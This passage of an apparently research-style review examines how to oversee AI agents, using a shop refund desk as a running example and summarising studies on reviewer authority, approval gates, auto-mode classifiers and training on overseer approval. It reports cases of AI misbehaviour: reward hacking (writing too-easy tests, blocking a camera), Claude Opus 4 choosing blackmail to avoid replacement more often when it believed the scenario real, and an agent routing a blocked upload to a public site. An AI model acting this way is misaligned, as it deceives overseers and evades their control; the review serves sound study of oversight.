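Time lists the commissars' first function as checking officers' loyalty and honesty, followed by keeping up morale and organising classes. Speed was never their main purpose, so a commissar who delayed every order by an hour could still have been worth having if he stopped one general from changing sides. A comparison of how fast units moved would not have measured that benefit.

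The commissar's value depended on how many officers were likely to betray the government. As that number fell, the benefit shrank but the delays he caused did not, which is essentially the argument of the 1942 decree. A firm could make the same argument for removing a monitor from an AI agent with a long record of good behaviour. But the agent's record may be weaker evidence than an officer's, because the firm may replace the agent's model every few months, while the officer was the same man from one battle to the next.

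The comparison also fails in other ways. An officer who disagreed with a commissar could fear for his career or his life, but a refund agent has no career to protect, so the army is a weak guide to whether close control makes an agent timid. Commissars also led and taught soldiers, so removing them removed more than a check on commanders. And an army can't fight the same battle twice, with and without commissars, whereas the shop can give its agent the same recorded request under both arrangements.

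### Making the overseer prove a violation

A commissar's authority covered everything the commander did. A narrower limit would let overseers overrule an agent only if they can show that it broke a rule they are there to uphold. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested such a limit on two small AI models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

In each task, an agent proposes one of seven options. It must first respect a fixed limit, then choose the best option within that limit. In the spatial task, the options are policies at different distances from what seven imaginary parties want. The policy must not be too far from what one protected party wants. The best policy within that limit has the smallest total distance, weighted by how strongly each party feels.

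A second AI model reviews the proposal. It sees the same information and has the same two duties, and it writes down the relevant figures, whether the proposal breaks the limit, and which option it recommends. Ali then applied two rules to the same written review:

- **Free authority.** The reviewer's recommendation replaces the proposal.
- **Evidence requirement.** The recommendation replaces the proposal only if software confirms that the proposal breaks the limit and the replacement doesn't.

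For each of 96 tasks, he planted three kinds of proposal: the correct one, one that broke the limit, and one that respected the limit but wasn't the best. The evidence requirement can't make the correct proposal worse or improve the one that wasn't the best, because neither breaks the limit. The experiment measures how much this matters with real reviewers.

With free authority, each model made 85 of the 96 correct proposals worse in the spatial task. The second test used portfolios of public projects. Each portfolio had to stay within a budget and cover enough of a protected group, and the best portfolio met both requirements with the greatest public benefit. The table shows how many more or fewer best choices, out of 96, each model made under the evidence requirement than with free authority.

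| Task | Reviewer | Correct proposals | Proposals that broke the limit | Allowed but not the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen | +85 | 0 | −2 |
| Spatial | Mistral | +85 | 0 | −6 |
| Portfolios | Qwen | +57 | −2 | −49 |
| Portfolios | Mistral | +39 | 0 | −84 |

The restriction did almost no harm in the spatial task because the reviewers hardly ever found a better option, but they often found one in the portfolio task. When free to do so, Mistral improved 84 of the 96 portfolios that were allowed but second-best, so the restriction lowered the share improved by 87.5 percentage points.

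### Why the free reviewers did so badly

The spatial reviewers did worse than chance. With free authority, Qwen ended on the best option in 23 of 288 reviews and Mistral in 24, about 8% each, while picking one of the seven options at random would be right 14% of the time, so the reviewers must have been consistently selecting by some other criterion.

In Ali's other results, the two models made their own proposals for the spatial tasks, and most of these respected the limit but weren't the best. In 68 of 74 such cases for Qwen and 88 of 89 for Mistral, the model had chosen the option that was best for the protected party. It had treated a limit that it only had to respect as the goal. If the models did the same when reviewing, they behaved like an overseer with different priorities, even though nobody had given them different priorities.

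Results from an earlier, easier version, in which only one option respected the limit and was therefore automatically the best, fit this explanation. Free reviewers spoiled only eight of 96 correct proposals with Qwen and five with Mistral. They could apply the first duty reasonably well and had trouble mainly when they also had to weigh the second. Similarly, an AI monitor at a refund desk, told to prevent fraud first and keep customers happy second, might treat every refund as a fraud question.

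Asking reviewers to write more down did not reliably help. When they also had to record the total distance of their recommended option, Mistral found the best option more often (34 times instead of 24) but also broke the limit more often. Qwen found the best option less often (17 times instead of 23).

### How often the agent is already right

Whether the evidence requirement helps depends on what the agent tends to propose. If shares $\pi_C$, $\pi_V$ and $\pi_U$ of its proposals are correct, in violation, and allowed but not the best, the requirement changes the rate of best choices by

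$$\Delta = \pi_C\,\delta_C + \pi_V\,\delta_V + \pi_U\,\delta_U$$

where each $\delta$ is the effect on that kind of proposal. Suppose an agent's portfolios are 60% correct, 10% in violation and 30% second-best. At the measured rates, the requirement would raise the share of best choices by about 20 percentage points with Qwen as the reviewer, and lower it by about two with Mistral.

Setting violations aside, the requirement helps in the spatial task if more than 2.3% of the agent's allowed proposals are already the best with Qwen, or 6.6% with Mistral. In the portfolio task, the thresholds are 46.2% with Qwen and 68.3% with Mistral. The requirement is therefore useful for an agent that is usually right, while an agent that seldom breaks rules but often proposes second-best options has more to gain from a reviewer without it.

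When the models reviewed real proposals instead of planted ones, the effects were small. Qwen's own spatial proposals were correct in 8 of 96 tasks. A free reviewer reduced that to 3, and a restricted one raised it to 9. Mistral's were correct in 4. That rose to 6 with a free reviewer and stayed at 4 with a restricted one.

The evidence requirement better protected the first duty. It raised the share of final choices that respected the limit by 7.6 percentage points for Qwen and 1.0 for Mistral across the planted spatial proposals, and by 28.5 and 4.2 in the portfolio task. Free reviewers sometimes replaced an allowed option with a forbidden one, which the software would have stopped.

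### Letting the reviewer keep the proposal

The first version of the test may have encouraged reviewers to interfere, because they always had to recommend something, although they could recommend the original proposal. Ali therefore repeated the spatial test on 48 tasks with an explicit choice between keeping the proposal, replacing it and escalating it as too uncertain, but neither model ever escalated.

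| | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals spoiled | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Violations replaced with an allowed option | 27 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Second-best proposals changed to the best option | 0 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Second-best proposals changed to a forbidden option | 0 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

The option to keep a proposal made Qwen so reluctant to replace proposals that it kept every allowed one and also 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral had the same option but replaced every correct proposal. A firm that tested only one of these models would conclude either that the option solves the problem (Qwen) or that it makes matters worse (Mistral).

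The evidence requirement made no difference to Qwen in this test. It protected all 48 correct proposals from Mistral and prevented Mistral's five new violations, but it also blocked Mistral's 30 improvements.

These results come from two small, compressed models running on a single desktop chip, with the same model proposing and reviewing. The tasks are artificial tables with one right answer that software can compute, and no human reviewed anything. Ali warns against generalising from either version of the test. The results don't predict how a compliance officer or a stronger monitor would behave, but they show that the same written review can help or harm depending on what authority it carries.

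### What the compliance officer could still block

If the officer needed evidence to stop a refund, she could stop one to a different card where policy forbids that, because the order record shows which card the customer used. She couldn't stop the refund for the toaster, because no rule forbids refunds without a receipt and she only thinks the risk is more serious than the manager does.

To block such refunds, she would have to persuade the shop to adopt a rule, such as requiring a receipt for refunds above €50. She and the manager would then argue about how much risk to accept once, in front of someone responsible for both complaints and fraud, instead of in every case. The shop would also have a record of its decision.

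Ali points out, however, that the requirement will reliably enforce the wrong objective if the protected duty is incomplete. A new kind of fraud may break no written rule, and the officer might recognise it well before she could prove it. He suggests, but doesn't test, a mixed arrangement in which a reviewer can act alone on violations that software can verify but must refer other objections to a person or put them to a vote.

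### Telling a disagreement from a mistake

Ali's reviewers had the same duties as the agents they checked, so his experiment doesn't measure the effect of giving an overseer a different goal. To measure that, the shop could keep the agent, the requests and the monitor the same, change only the price of risk in the monitor's instructions from €3 to €8, and record the value lost and the risk avoided at each price.

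Such a test could also separate disagreements from mistakes. Replacing a faulty kettle carries no risk in the example, so blocking it is wrong whatever price the monitor puts on risk. Blocking the voucher makes sense only if that price is above €6 a unit, and allowing the refund to a different card makes sense only if it is below €2.50. A monitor that does both isn't applying a consistent price.

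The shop could give the officer the same set of cases, with the estimates of value and risk. If her vetoes are consistent with a price of about €8, the shop has to decide whether it agrees with her. If they aren't consistent with any price, she may be misjudging the cases, or she may know about a risk that the estimates leave out, and the shop should ask her which before it overrules her.

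## Whether oversight makes an agent less willing to act on its own

When the compliance officer vetoes an unusual refund, her log records what the shop lost as a result. If her vetoes also make the agent stop suggesting unusual refunds or alerting the warehouse about faulty kettles, the shop loses useful actions that no log records. Economists have studied this kind of loss among people, and their explanations suggest what to look for in an AI agent.

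### Why people who expect to be overruled try less hard

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who has formal authority but knows little about a question will usually approve what her subordinate proposes, so in practice the subordinate has real authority.

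Suppose a shop manager asks a clerk to find a way to reduce complaints about late parcels. The model has four steps:

1. The clerk investigates the options, and learns what each would achieve with probability $e$. A higher $e$ takes more effort.
2. The manager also investigates, and learns the same with probability $E$.
3. If she learns the answer, she picks the option she prefers, whatever the clerk has found.
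4. If only the clerk learns it, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because a blind choice would probably be worse. If neither learns it, nothing changes.

The clerk's favourite option is worth $b$ to him. When the manager knows the answer, she makes the same choice whether or not he did any work, so his effort matters only when she doesn't know. He therefore works up to the point where

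$$(1-E)\,b = g'(e)$$

where $g'(e)$ is the cost to him of slightly raising his chance of success. The more she investigates, the less reason he has to.

Suppose the manager's favourite option is worth €100 to her, the clerk's favourite is worth €80 to her on average, and his effort follows $e = 0.8(1-E)$. The table leaves out the cost of her time.

| Manager learns the answer | Clerk learns the answer | Average value to the manager | Value if the clerk's chance stayed at 80% |
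|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | €64 | €64 |
| 20% | 64% | €61 | €71 |
| 50% | 40% | €66 | €82 |
| 80% | 16% | €83 | €93 |

She is worse off if she investigates a little herself than if she doesn't investigate at all. She gains only if she learns the answer more than about 44% of the time.

A busy manager investigates less, which restores the clerk's reason to try. Aghion and Tirole show that, in one sense, the best organisations always overload their managers. Urgent decisions and a manager's reputation for leaving small matters alone have a similar effect. If she gave the clerk formal authority, he would work harder still because she couldn't overrule him, but she would sometimes get the €80 option when she knew of a better one. If he can start without approval but she can stop him later at some cost, his initiative and her control both fall between their levels when she has formal authority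 and when he does.

These results apply when nobody knows in advance which option is best. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. The clerk has less reason to look for a good courier if the manager regularly replaces his choice with her own, but not if she only checks whether he took a bribe from a courier.

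### The hidden costs of control

People may also try less hard because they dislike being controlled. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this in a laboratory game. An agent started with 120 points and could give any number of them to a principal, who received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum gift of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group, or set no minimum.

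| Minimum the principal could require | Average gift when left free | Average gift under the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who reacted negatively said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. The highest minimum still left principals better off because it forced the least generous agents to give much more.

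In *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (2012), Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the games with the two lower minimums, using 476 participants, and found a weaker effect. Control still led some people to give less, but usually not enough to cancel out the principal's gain from requiring a minimum. The game also measures generosity more than initiative, since the agent has nothing to discover and no chance to act unasked.

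### What could carry over to an AI agent

A refund agent doesn't necessarily resent its supervisor, and it doesn't give up free time by working harder. It also usually doesn't know how often the supervisor will overrule it. If its effort doesn't depend on how closely the supervisor checks its work, the last column of the clerk's table applies, and the only drawback of more checking is the time it takes.

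Training could still produce something like the clerk's behaviour. Suppose a developer rewards an agent when overseers accept its proposals and deducts a little for each step it takes. If overseers often substitute their own choice, a long search for a better option will rarely increase the agent's total reward, and the agent may learn not to search. A model that has learned from human writing might also imitate how distrusted employees behave. Both ideas are conjectures, and experiments on people can't confirm them.

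Oversight could reduce an AI agent's initiative through gates that make it stop, training that rewards what overseers approve, or a change in behaviour when the agent infers that someone is watching. Each needs its own evidence because the remedies differ. An operator can remove a gate in an afternoon but can't easily undo what a model has learned in training.

### Gates that make the agent stop

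An approval gate reduces an agent's initiative by definition, since the agent has to stop and ask. How much this matters depends on how often people leave the gate on. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of every action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

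Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Approval fatigue could explain why people turn off the prompts, but it wouldn't explain why they interrupt more.

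Other explanations are possible. Anthropic's analysis, published in February 2026, covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Turns may also last longer without approval prompts, which would give people more chances to interrupt each one.

Anthropic argues that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before shortening somewhat. The growth was smooth, whereas better models alone would probably have caused a jump at each release. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But better models would produce both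 changes, so these figures don't show that the agent succeeded because people intervened less.

When a classifier replaces the human approver, a refusal need not end the work. Anthropic reports that in Claude Code's auto mode, the agent usually responds to a block by finding a safer route or asking the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to manual approvals. In one case inside the company, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this unwanted initiative, and the user decided what to do next.

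Anthropic also says that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and enthusiastic users may be more likely both to adopt auto mode and to produce more code. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, shorter waits could explain it without the agent taking useful, unrequested steps more often.

To measure that, the refund desk could prepare 60 test cases in which an unrequested step would help, such as the twelfth complaint about the same kettle, and run them with and without the gate. For each run, someone would record whether the agent took the step, asked permission to take it, or ignored the opportunity. Asking only delays the agent, while ignoring the opportunity means it has lost some initiative. If 30% of the cases turn out differently with the gate than without it, 60 cases are about enough to detect a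 fall of 20 percentage points. A second set of cases, in which the extra step would do harm, would show how much bad initiative the gate removes.

### When the agent decides to ask

Agents also stop to ask questions when no approval step requires it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model has some sense of its uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data come from a single product, and Claude classified them.

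Some of these stops are weak evidence of how willing the agent is to act on its own. In 12% of them the agent needed a password, token or other access, and in 13% the request was vague or incomplete. Of the human interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. The agent might have avoided some of those interruptions by asking sooner. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

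These rates can't show whether an agent asks too often, because that depends on when its user would have wanted a question. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected data on this for *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* by having 20 people each complete 20 web tasks with CowPilot, the agent that lets people take over at any step. Half of the tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the rest. The researchers call the resulting 400 runs CowCorpus.

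People stepped in to correct errors, to help with awkward web pages, and to express preferences they hadn't thought to mention. Someone who asked for toothpaste, for example, might realise that the brand mattered only when they saw the agent choosing one. Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four styles:

- **Hands-off** users almost never stepped in.
- **Takeover** users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves.
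- **Hands-on** users stepped in often and took turns with the agent.
- **Collaborative** users stepped in selectively, usually earlier, and handed control back.

The researchers chose to sort people into four groups of about five, so the boundaries between the groups are uncertain. But if people differ this much, the same number of questions will be too many for one user and too few for another.

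Guo and colleagues then tested whether AI models could predict the steps at which a person would intervene. The test had 251 steps, none from hands-off users, and people intervened at about 37 of them. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines the share of interventions a model finds with the share of its predicted interventions that are correct).

| Who decides when to ask | Questions asked | Interventions anticipated | Unneeded questions |
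|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at every step | 251 | 37 | 214 |
| Gemma 27B, untrained | 222 | 34 | 188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 16 | 59 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 12 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 | 36 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained model is right on about 85% of steps, but so is a rule of never asking. The model finds eight interventions with only eight unneeded questions, but misses the other 29. Gemini finds eight more interventions but asks 51 more unneeded questions, so its approach is better only if missing an intervention is worse than roughly six unneeded questions. That could easily be true for a large refund and false for a toothpaste brand. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may predict better.

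Even a model that perfectly predicted when people intervene would repeat their mistakes. If nobody notices that the agent has used an estimated price, nobody intervenes, and a model trained on that run learns that the agent had no reason to ask.

Guo and colleagues also built a version of the agent, PlowPilot, that asks for help only when a model predicts that the user will intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 had rated CowPilot. Only four of the 16 had used both versions, and the ratings measure how people felt about the agent rather than how many tasks it completed.

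### Training on what the overseer approves

How often an agent asks also depends on its training. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In the table above, training cut the number of questions Gemma would ask from 222 to 16, because people had left most steps alone. Similar training could make an agent less willing to act on its own if the data came from overseers who stepped in constantly.

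Training on approval can also affect which plans an agent considers. The clearest example is MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method that Google DeepMind published in January 2025. Its purpose was to prevent *reward hacking*, where an agent earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for the rewards that follow it, while MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

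$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + A_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward for step $t$, and $A_t$ is how useful the overseer expects that step to be later. The agent gains nothing from a plan whose benefit the overseer can't see.

Suppose the refund agent can take one of three steps, with the same immediate reward. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Later reward the software measures | Supervisor's forecast | True value to the shop |
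|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the usual procedure | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Alert the warehouse | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Send a form so long that customers give up | 12 | 0 | −5 |

Ordinary training would favour the long form, because customers who give up don't complain. MONA would favour the usual procedure. This avoids the harm but also loses the warehouse alert, because the supervisor doesn't see how the alert would help. If someone explained the kettle problem to him and his forecast rose above 6, MONA would favour the alert. An agent trained with MONA therefore learns to take initiative only when its overseer understands the benefit.

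DeepMind's experiments were small. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it when the program passed, so it learned to write tests that were too easy. Under MONA, an overseer judged the tests on their own merits, so writing easy ones no longer increased its reward. In a simple grid world, an agent with ordinary training learned to block a camera to collect extra reward, but the MONA agent didn't. These experiments support the claim about reward hacking, but they don't show how many good plans a refund agent would lose. In April 2025, DeepMind included MONA in its wider safety plans as a way to keep agents' long-term planning understandable to people.

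An agent trained with MONA can still learn to make a single step look better than it is. If it is trained on the supervisor's approval, it may learn to write the easily skimmed plans that Mitchell and colleagues worry about, and may propose fewer unusual steps only because they take longer to explain.

### Behaving differently when watched

A model may also behave differently because it infers that someone is watching, even if nothing blocks its actions. The best evidence concerns tests rather than everyday supervision. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It chose blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

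The researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random. A model already inclined to refuse may have been more likely to mention a test, so the belief may not explain the whole difference. Blackmail is also a kind of initiative that everyone wants to prevent. It is still conjecture that an agent under observation would send fewer useful alerts to the warehouse.

The refund desk could test this with the same planted cases. It would keep every check the same and, in half of the runs, add one sentence to the agent's instructions to tell it that a supervisor reads each step. If the agent took fewer useful steps in those runs, the shop could delete the sentence and keep the checks, unless the sentence also prevented harmful steps.

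## Choosing where checks go and what they may stop

After measuring these effects, the shop still has to decide which actions need its supervisor's approval, when he should see them, and what he may do if he disagrees. Every arrangement fails in some way, and the shop can usually tell how from the desk's records.

### Which actions need approval

Most designs start from whether anyone can undo an action and how much it could cost. The refund desk might sort its actions like this:

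| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Likely worst loss | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | None | None |
| Change a delivery address | Until the parcel leaves | €80 | Monitor |
| Refund €40 | Seldom | €40 | Friday sample |
| Refund €400 | Seldom | €400 | Approval first |
| Delete a customer's account | No | Unknown | Approval first |

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly distinguishes actions that change something from less consequential steps. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the burden of oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent, which is an argument against putting a gate on every step.

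A threshold fails when a large action is split into small ones. Three refunds of €190 to one card never reach the supervisor because each is under the €200 limit. The records would show an unusual number of refunds just under the limit, or several to the same card, and the shop could then apply the limit to each customer's weekly total. Coding agents pose the same problem. According to the blog gu-log (2026), the automatic check in Anthropic's Claude Code treats a chain of commands as one action, so if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the check examines what the program does.

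A gate can also cover actions that don't need approval. If the supervisor has approved 400 address changes without refusing one, either nearly all of them were fine or he has stopped reading them. The shop could find out which by planting a few bad requests. If he was reading carefully, the true share of bad changes is probably below 0.75%, and the shop could drop that gate.

### Approving the plan or each action

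Reading one plan for three minutes takes less time than answering 30 prompts at 15 seconds each. Claude Code's users also reject plans far more often than prompts, though more careful reading is probably not the only reason.

Plan approval fails when the agent departs from the plan or carries out a sensible plan badly. Software can detect departures by comparing the log with the approved plan, and can request approval again when an action isn't in the plan. This comparison doesn't reveal bad execution, so someone has to check a sample of results.

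A compromise is to require human approval between the stages of a task. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this on AI-assisted social science. A person had to approve the research question, then the method for separating cause from correlation, and finally publication. They approved the first two before seeing the final estimates, so they couldn't favor a method for giving the answer they wanted.

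A system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 200 studies from four datasets, half with these gates and half without. Three experts, who didn't know which arrangement they were judging, found critical failures in 72% of the runs without gates and 16% of the runs with them. The gates can't take all the credit, because the system with gates also used fixed code to prepare the data and run the statistics, while the other let the model write its own. Another 80 runs separated the two changes:

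| Share of runs with a critical failure | With gates | Without gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Gates lowered the failure rate by 25 percentage points with the model's own code and by 15 with fixed code. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as 25 points about one time in five.

The failure rate also leaves out the runs that a person refused to publish. In one of these, the system tried to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation, but the groups it compared were already diverging before the scheme began. The AI reviewers played this down at first. The person at the last gate rightly refused to publish the study, but a gate that refused every study would also have a failure rate of zero.

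The published figures give a rough idea of how much useful work remained. With gates and fixed code, 35 of 100 runs lacked a credible method but only 16 counted as failures, so people presumably withheld at least 19. At most 65 studies were therefore sound, compared with 28 from the system without gates, and the number could be well below 65 if different runs failed on different criteria. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many good studies the gates stopped, which is needed to calculate a disruption rate.

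### When a gate is not worth having

The same paper has an economic model in which a researcher divides a fixed amount of attention between a gate at one stage and general oversight of the whole project. The best share for the gate is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1}{\psi_A}\ln\!\left(\frac{\chi\, n\, \psi_A}{\psi_Z}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of candidate outputs the AI generates at that stage, $\psi_A$ is how much attention achieves at the gate, and $\psi_Z$ is how much it achieves in general oversight. A higher $\chi$ means that the candidates are closer in quality and, by assumption, that each one adds more coordination work. If $\chi n \psi_A \le \psi_Z$, the gate isn't worth having.

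The gate should get 69% of the researcher's attention when $\chi = 2$, $n = 3$, $\psi_A = 2$ and $\psi_Z = 3$, and none when there is one candidate and $\chi = 1$. For the refund desk, this would favour general oversight when the agent makes a single routine proposal that the supervisor can rarely improve.

In Zhu and colleagues' equations, all of the attention goes to general oversight when there is no gate, although they call this case full automation. The equations can therefore help decide when to move attention away from a gate, but not when to stop oversight altogether. The experiment also didn't measure any of the four quantities.

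It did test a related prediction, that the architecture helps most where the data are least familiar to the AI. The failure rate fell most, from 88% to 16%, on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, which hardly appear in the medical literature. Among the other three datasets, the drop wasn't consistently larger for less familiar data.

### Waiting for an answer or carrying on

An agent waiting for approval can stop, or it can continue with work that the shop can discard. While a €400 refund awaits approval, the agent might prepare the reply to the customer and the return label. If a decision takes eight minutes and nine in ten requests are approved, continuing saves time on average unless undoing the work after a refusal takes more than 72 minutes.

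The calculation holds only if the work is reversible. An agent that tells a customer her refund is on its way has already committed the shop. The records would then show apologies to customers after refusals. The supervisor might also approve more often when the agent has carried on than when it has waited, because he doesn't want to break a promise. The shop could test this by choosing at random which requests make the agent wait and comparing how often he refuses in each group.

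### Advice, veto or replacement

Advice leaves the decision with the agent, so bad advice should do less harm than a bad order. It can still derail a run, as the critic's warnings did in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments. The signs are that the agent takes extra steps after a comment or repeats the same mistake despite it.

A veto reliably stops the action but doesn't finish the task. When a task fails after a veto, the log often shows that the agent gave up or tried the blocked action again in another form. Telling the agent why it was blocked gives it a chance to find another way to finish the task.

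Replacement can achieve the most because the overseer's action takes the place of the wrong one. Canale and Soulis found large gains from it, but Ali's unrestricted reviewers replaced correct proposals with worse ones, so he required proof of a violation. The shop should store the agent's original proposal beside each replacement and have someone judge a sample of these pairs without knowing which is which. Where possible, the supervisor could instead choose between two finished proposals.

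### An automatic filter before the overseer

Someone has to decide which steps the overseer reads, and simple software can do part of that job. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built SupervisorAgent, an AI overseer that reads a step only after such a filter has flagged it. No people took part in the supervision. On GAIA, the benchmark for general assistants, the filter flagged a step in any of these cases:

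- The step produced an error.
- The agent had made the same tool call five times in a row.
- The agent had taken another eight steps.
- The result was longer than 3,000 characters.

Depending on the reason for the flag, the overseer could let the agent continue, add a hint, replace the result with a corrected or shortened version, or ask another agent to check a fact. It could give at most two hints per subtask, so that it wouldn't keep correcting an agent that didn't respond to them.

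| | Success | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 50.9% | 528,000 | 234 seconds |
| With SupervisorAgent | 50.9% | 371,000 | 321 seconds |
| With SupervisorAgent, no shortening of results | 49.7% | 444,000 | 236 seconds |

SupervisorAgent cut token use by 29.68%, even counting its own tokens, without lowering the success rate. But each task took 37% longer, nearly all of it because SupervisorAgent shortened long results. Without that function, token use still fell by 16% and the time barely changed. The 1.2-point difference in success is only two tasks. A firm that pays for a lot of computing might keep shortening results, while one with customers waiting might turn it off.

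Token use fell by 50% on the 30 tasks that had used the most tokens. If Lin and colleagues picked those tasks from the runs they used as the baseline, some of that drop would have appeared anyway, because a task that uses unusually many tokens in one run is likely to use fewer in the next.

One of their examples shows how a hint can help. The agents had to find which meat a dog-harness company mentioned in a story on its website. With SupervisorAgent, an agent paging through the company's blog got a hint to search for the date instead, and found the answer (bacon). Without SupervisorAgent, the agents paged and searched at length and gave up. But they had also gone to the wrong company's website, so the missing hint may not explain their failure.

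The critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested lowered success rates on the same benchmark. SupervisorAgent may have done less harm because it responded to visible problems rather than predicted failures, and because it could decide a flagged step was fine. But the two studies used different agents, so this comparison is only suggestive.

This kind of filter can't detect a confident mistake. If the refund agent misreads the policy and pays €150 without any error message, nothing triggers a review. Lin and colleagues expect this to matter more with stronger models, whose mistakes are subtler. These mistakes won't appear in the log of flagged steps, so the shop has to read a random sample of the steps the filter let through.

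### Permission settings in coding agents

Anthropic has published the most detail about its approval tiers. Claude Code offers several, which differ mainly in what reaches a person:

| Setting | What a person approves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Every file change and shell command | People stop reading the prompts |
| Sandbox | Little, because isolation limits the damage | Each new capability needs configuring |
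| Auto mode | Actions that an AI classifier keeps blocking | The classifier makes mistakes |
| Skip permissions | Nothing | Unsafe in most situations |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published when the mode launched, described asking for approval each time as safe, but said it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. It left the mode optional for large companies and for customers who reach Claude through cloud providers, to give their administrators time to review the change. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called auto-review.

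According to gu-log, the classifier's default rules cover four kinds of action: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, crossing the boundary of what the user trusts, and bypassing review or affecting other people. Customers can define the trust boundary and add exceptions. These rules sort actions by possible harm, as the refund desk's table does.

The classifier works in stages. On 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. If a person had to answer every false alarm, they would get about 85 unnecessary prompts per 1,000 harmless actions from the first stage alone, and about four from the full classifier.

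The classifier also doesn't see what the agent's tools return, as the newsletter *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* explains, so hidden instructions on a web page can't trick it directly. A refund monitor that never read customers' messages would be equally hard to trick, but it couldn't tell that a customer had asked for the new card.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Removing most prompts should produce a large increase, so the figure measures how much less Claude interrupts people, not whether it does better work.

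The share of dangerous actions the classifier misses depends heavily on the test. Anthropic has reported miss rates of 11% for the commands it planted in its study of testers and 17% in an earlier evaluation. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 scenarios that varied in how risky the task was and how much it could affect. In that test, auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%).

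The stress test used deliberately difficult cases, and another Claude model did the initial judging, with people verifying its verdicts. The 81% miss rate therefore doesn't estimate how often the classifier would miss in ordinary use. The result does suggest that a classifier can be good at recognising obviously destructive commands but poor at judging whether a plausible action exceeds what the user asked for. The refund desk's cases would mostly require the second kind of judgment, so it should test any filter on them.

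### When to loosen or tighten

A good record is a reason to loosen checks only if the agent earned it. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, looks for the least oversight that still meets a quality target. His theory separates the agent's raw success rate, $\sigma_{\text{raw}}$, from the rate after correction. If a reviewer reads everything and corrects a share $c$ of the errors, the corrected rate is

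$$\sigma_{\text{corr}} = \sigma_{\text{raw}} + (1-\sigma_{\text{raw}})\,c$$

Suppose the supervisor corrects 70% of errors and the agent's raw success rate falls from 90% to 80%. The agent is now making twice as many mistakes, but the success rate after correction falls only from 97% to 94%. Azevedo calls this *masking*. In his simulations, a policy that granted autonomy based on corrected results granted 36% too much. The shop can avoid the problem by saving each proposal before the supervisor changes it.

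The equation also shows how much a reviewer has to read. To reach a target of $p_{\min}$, the share of outputs under review must be at least

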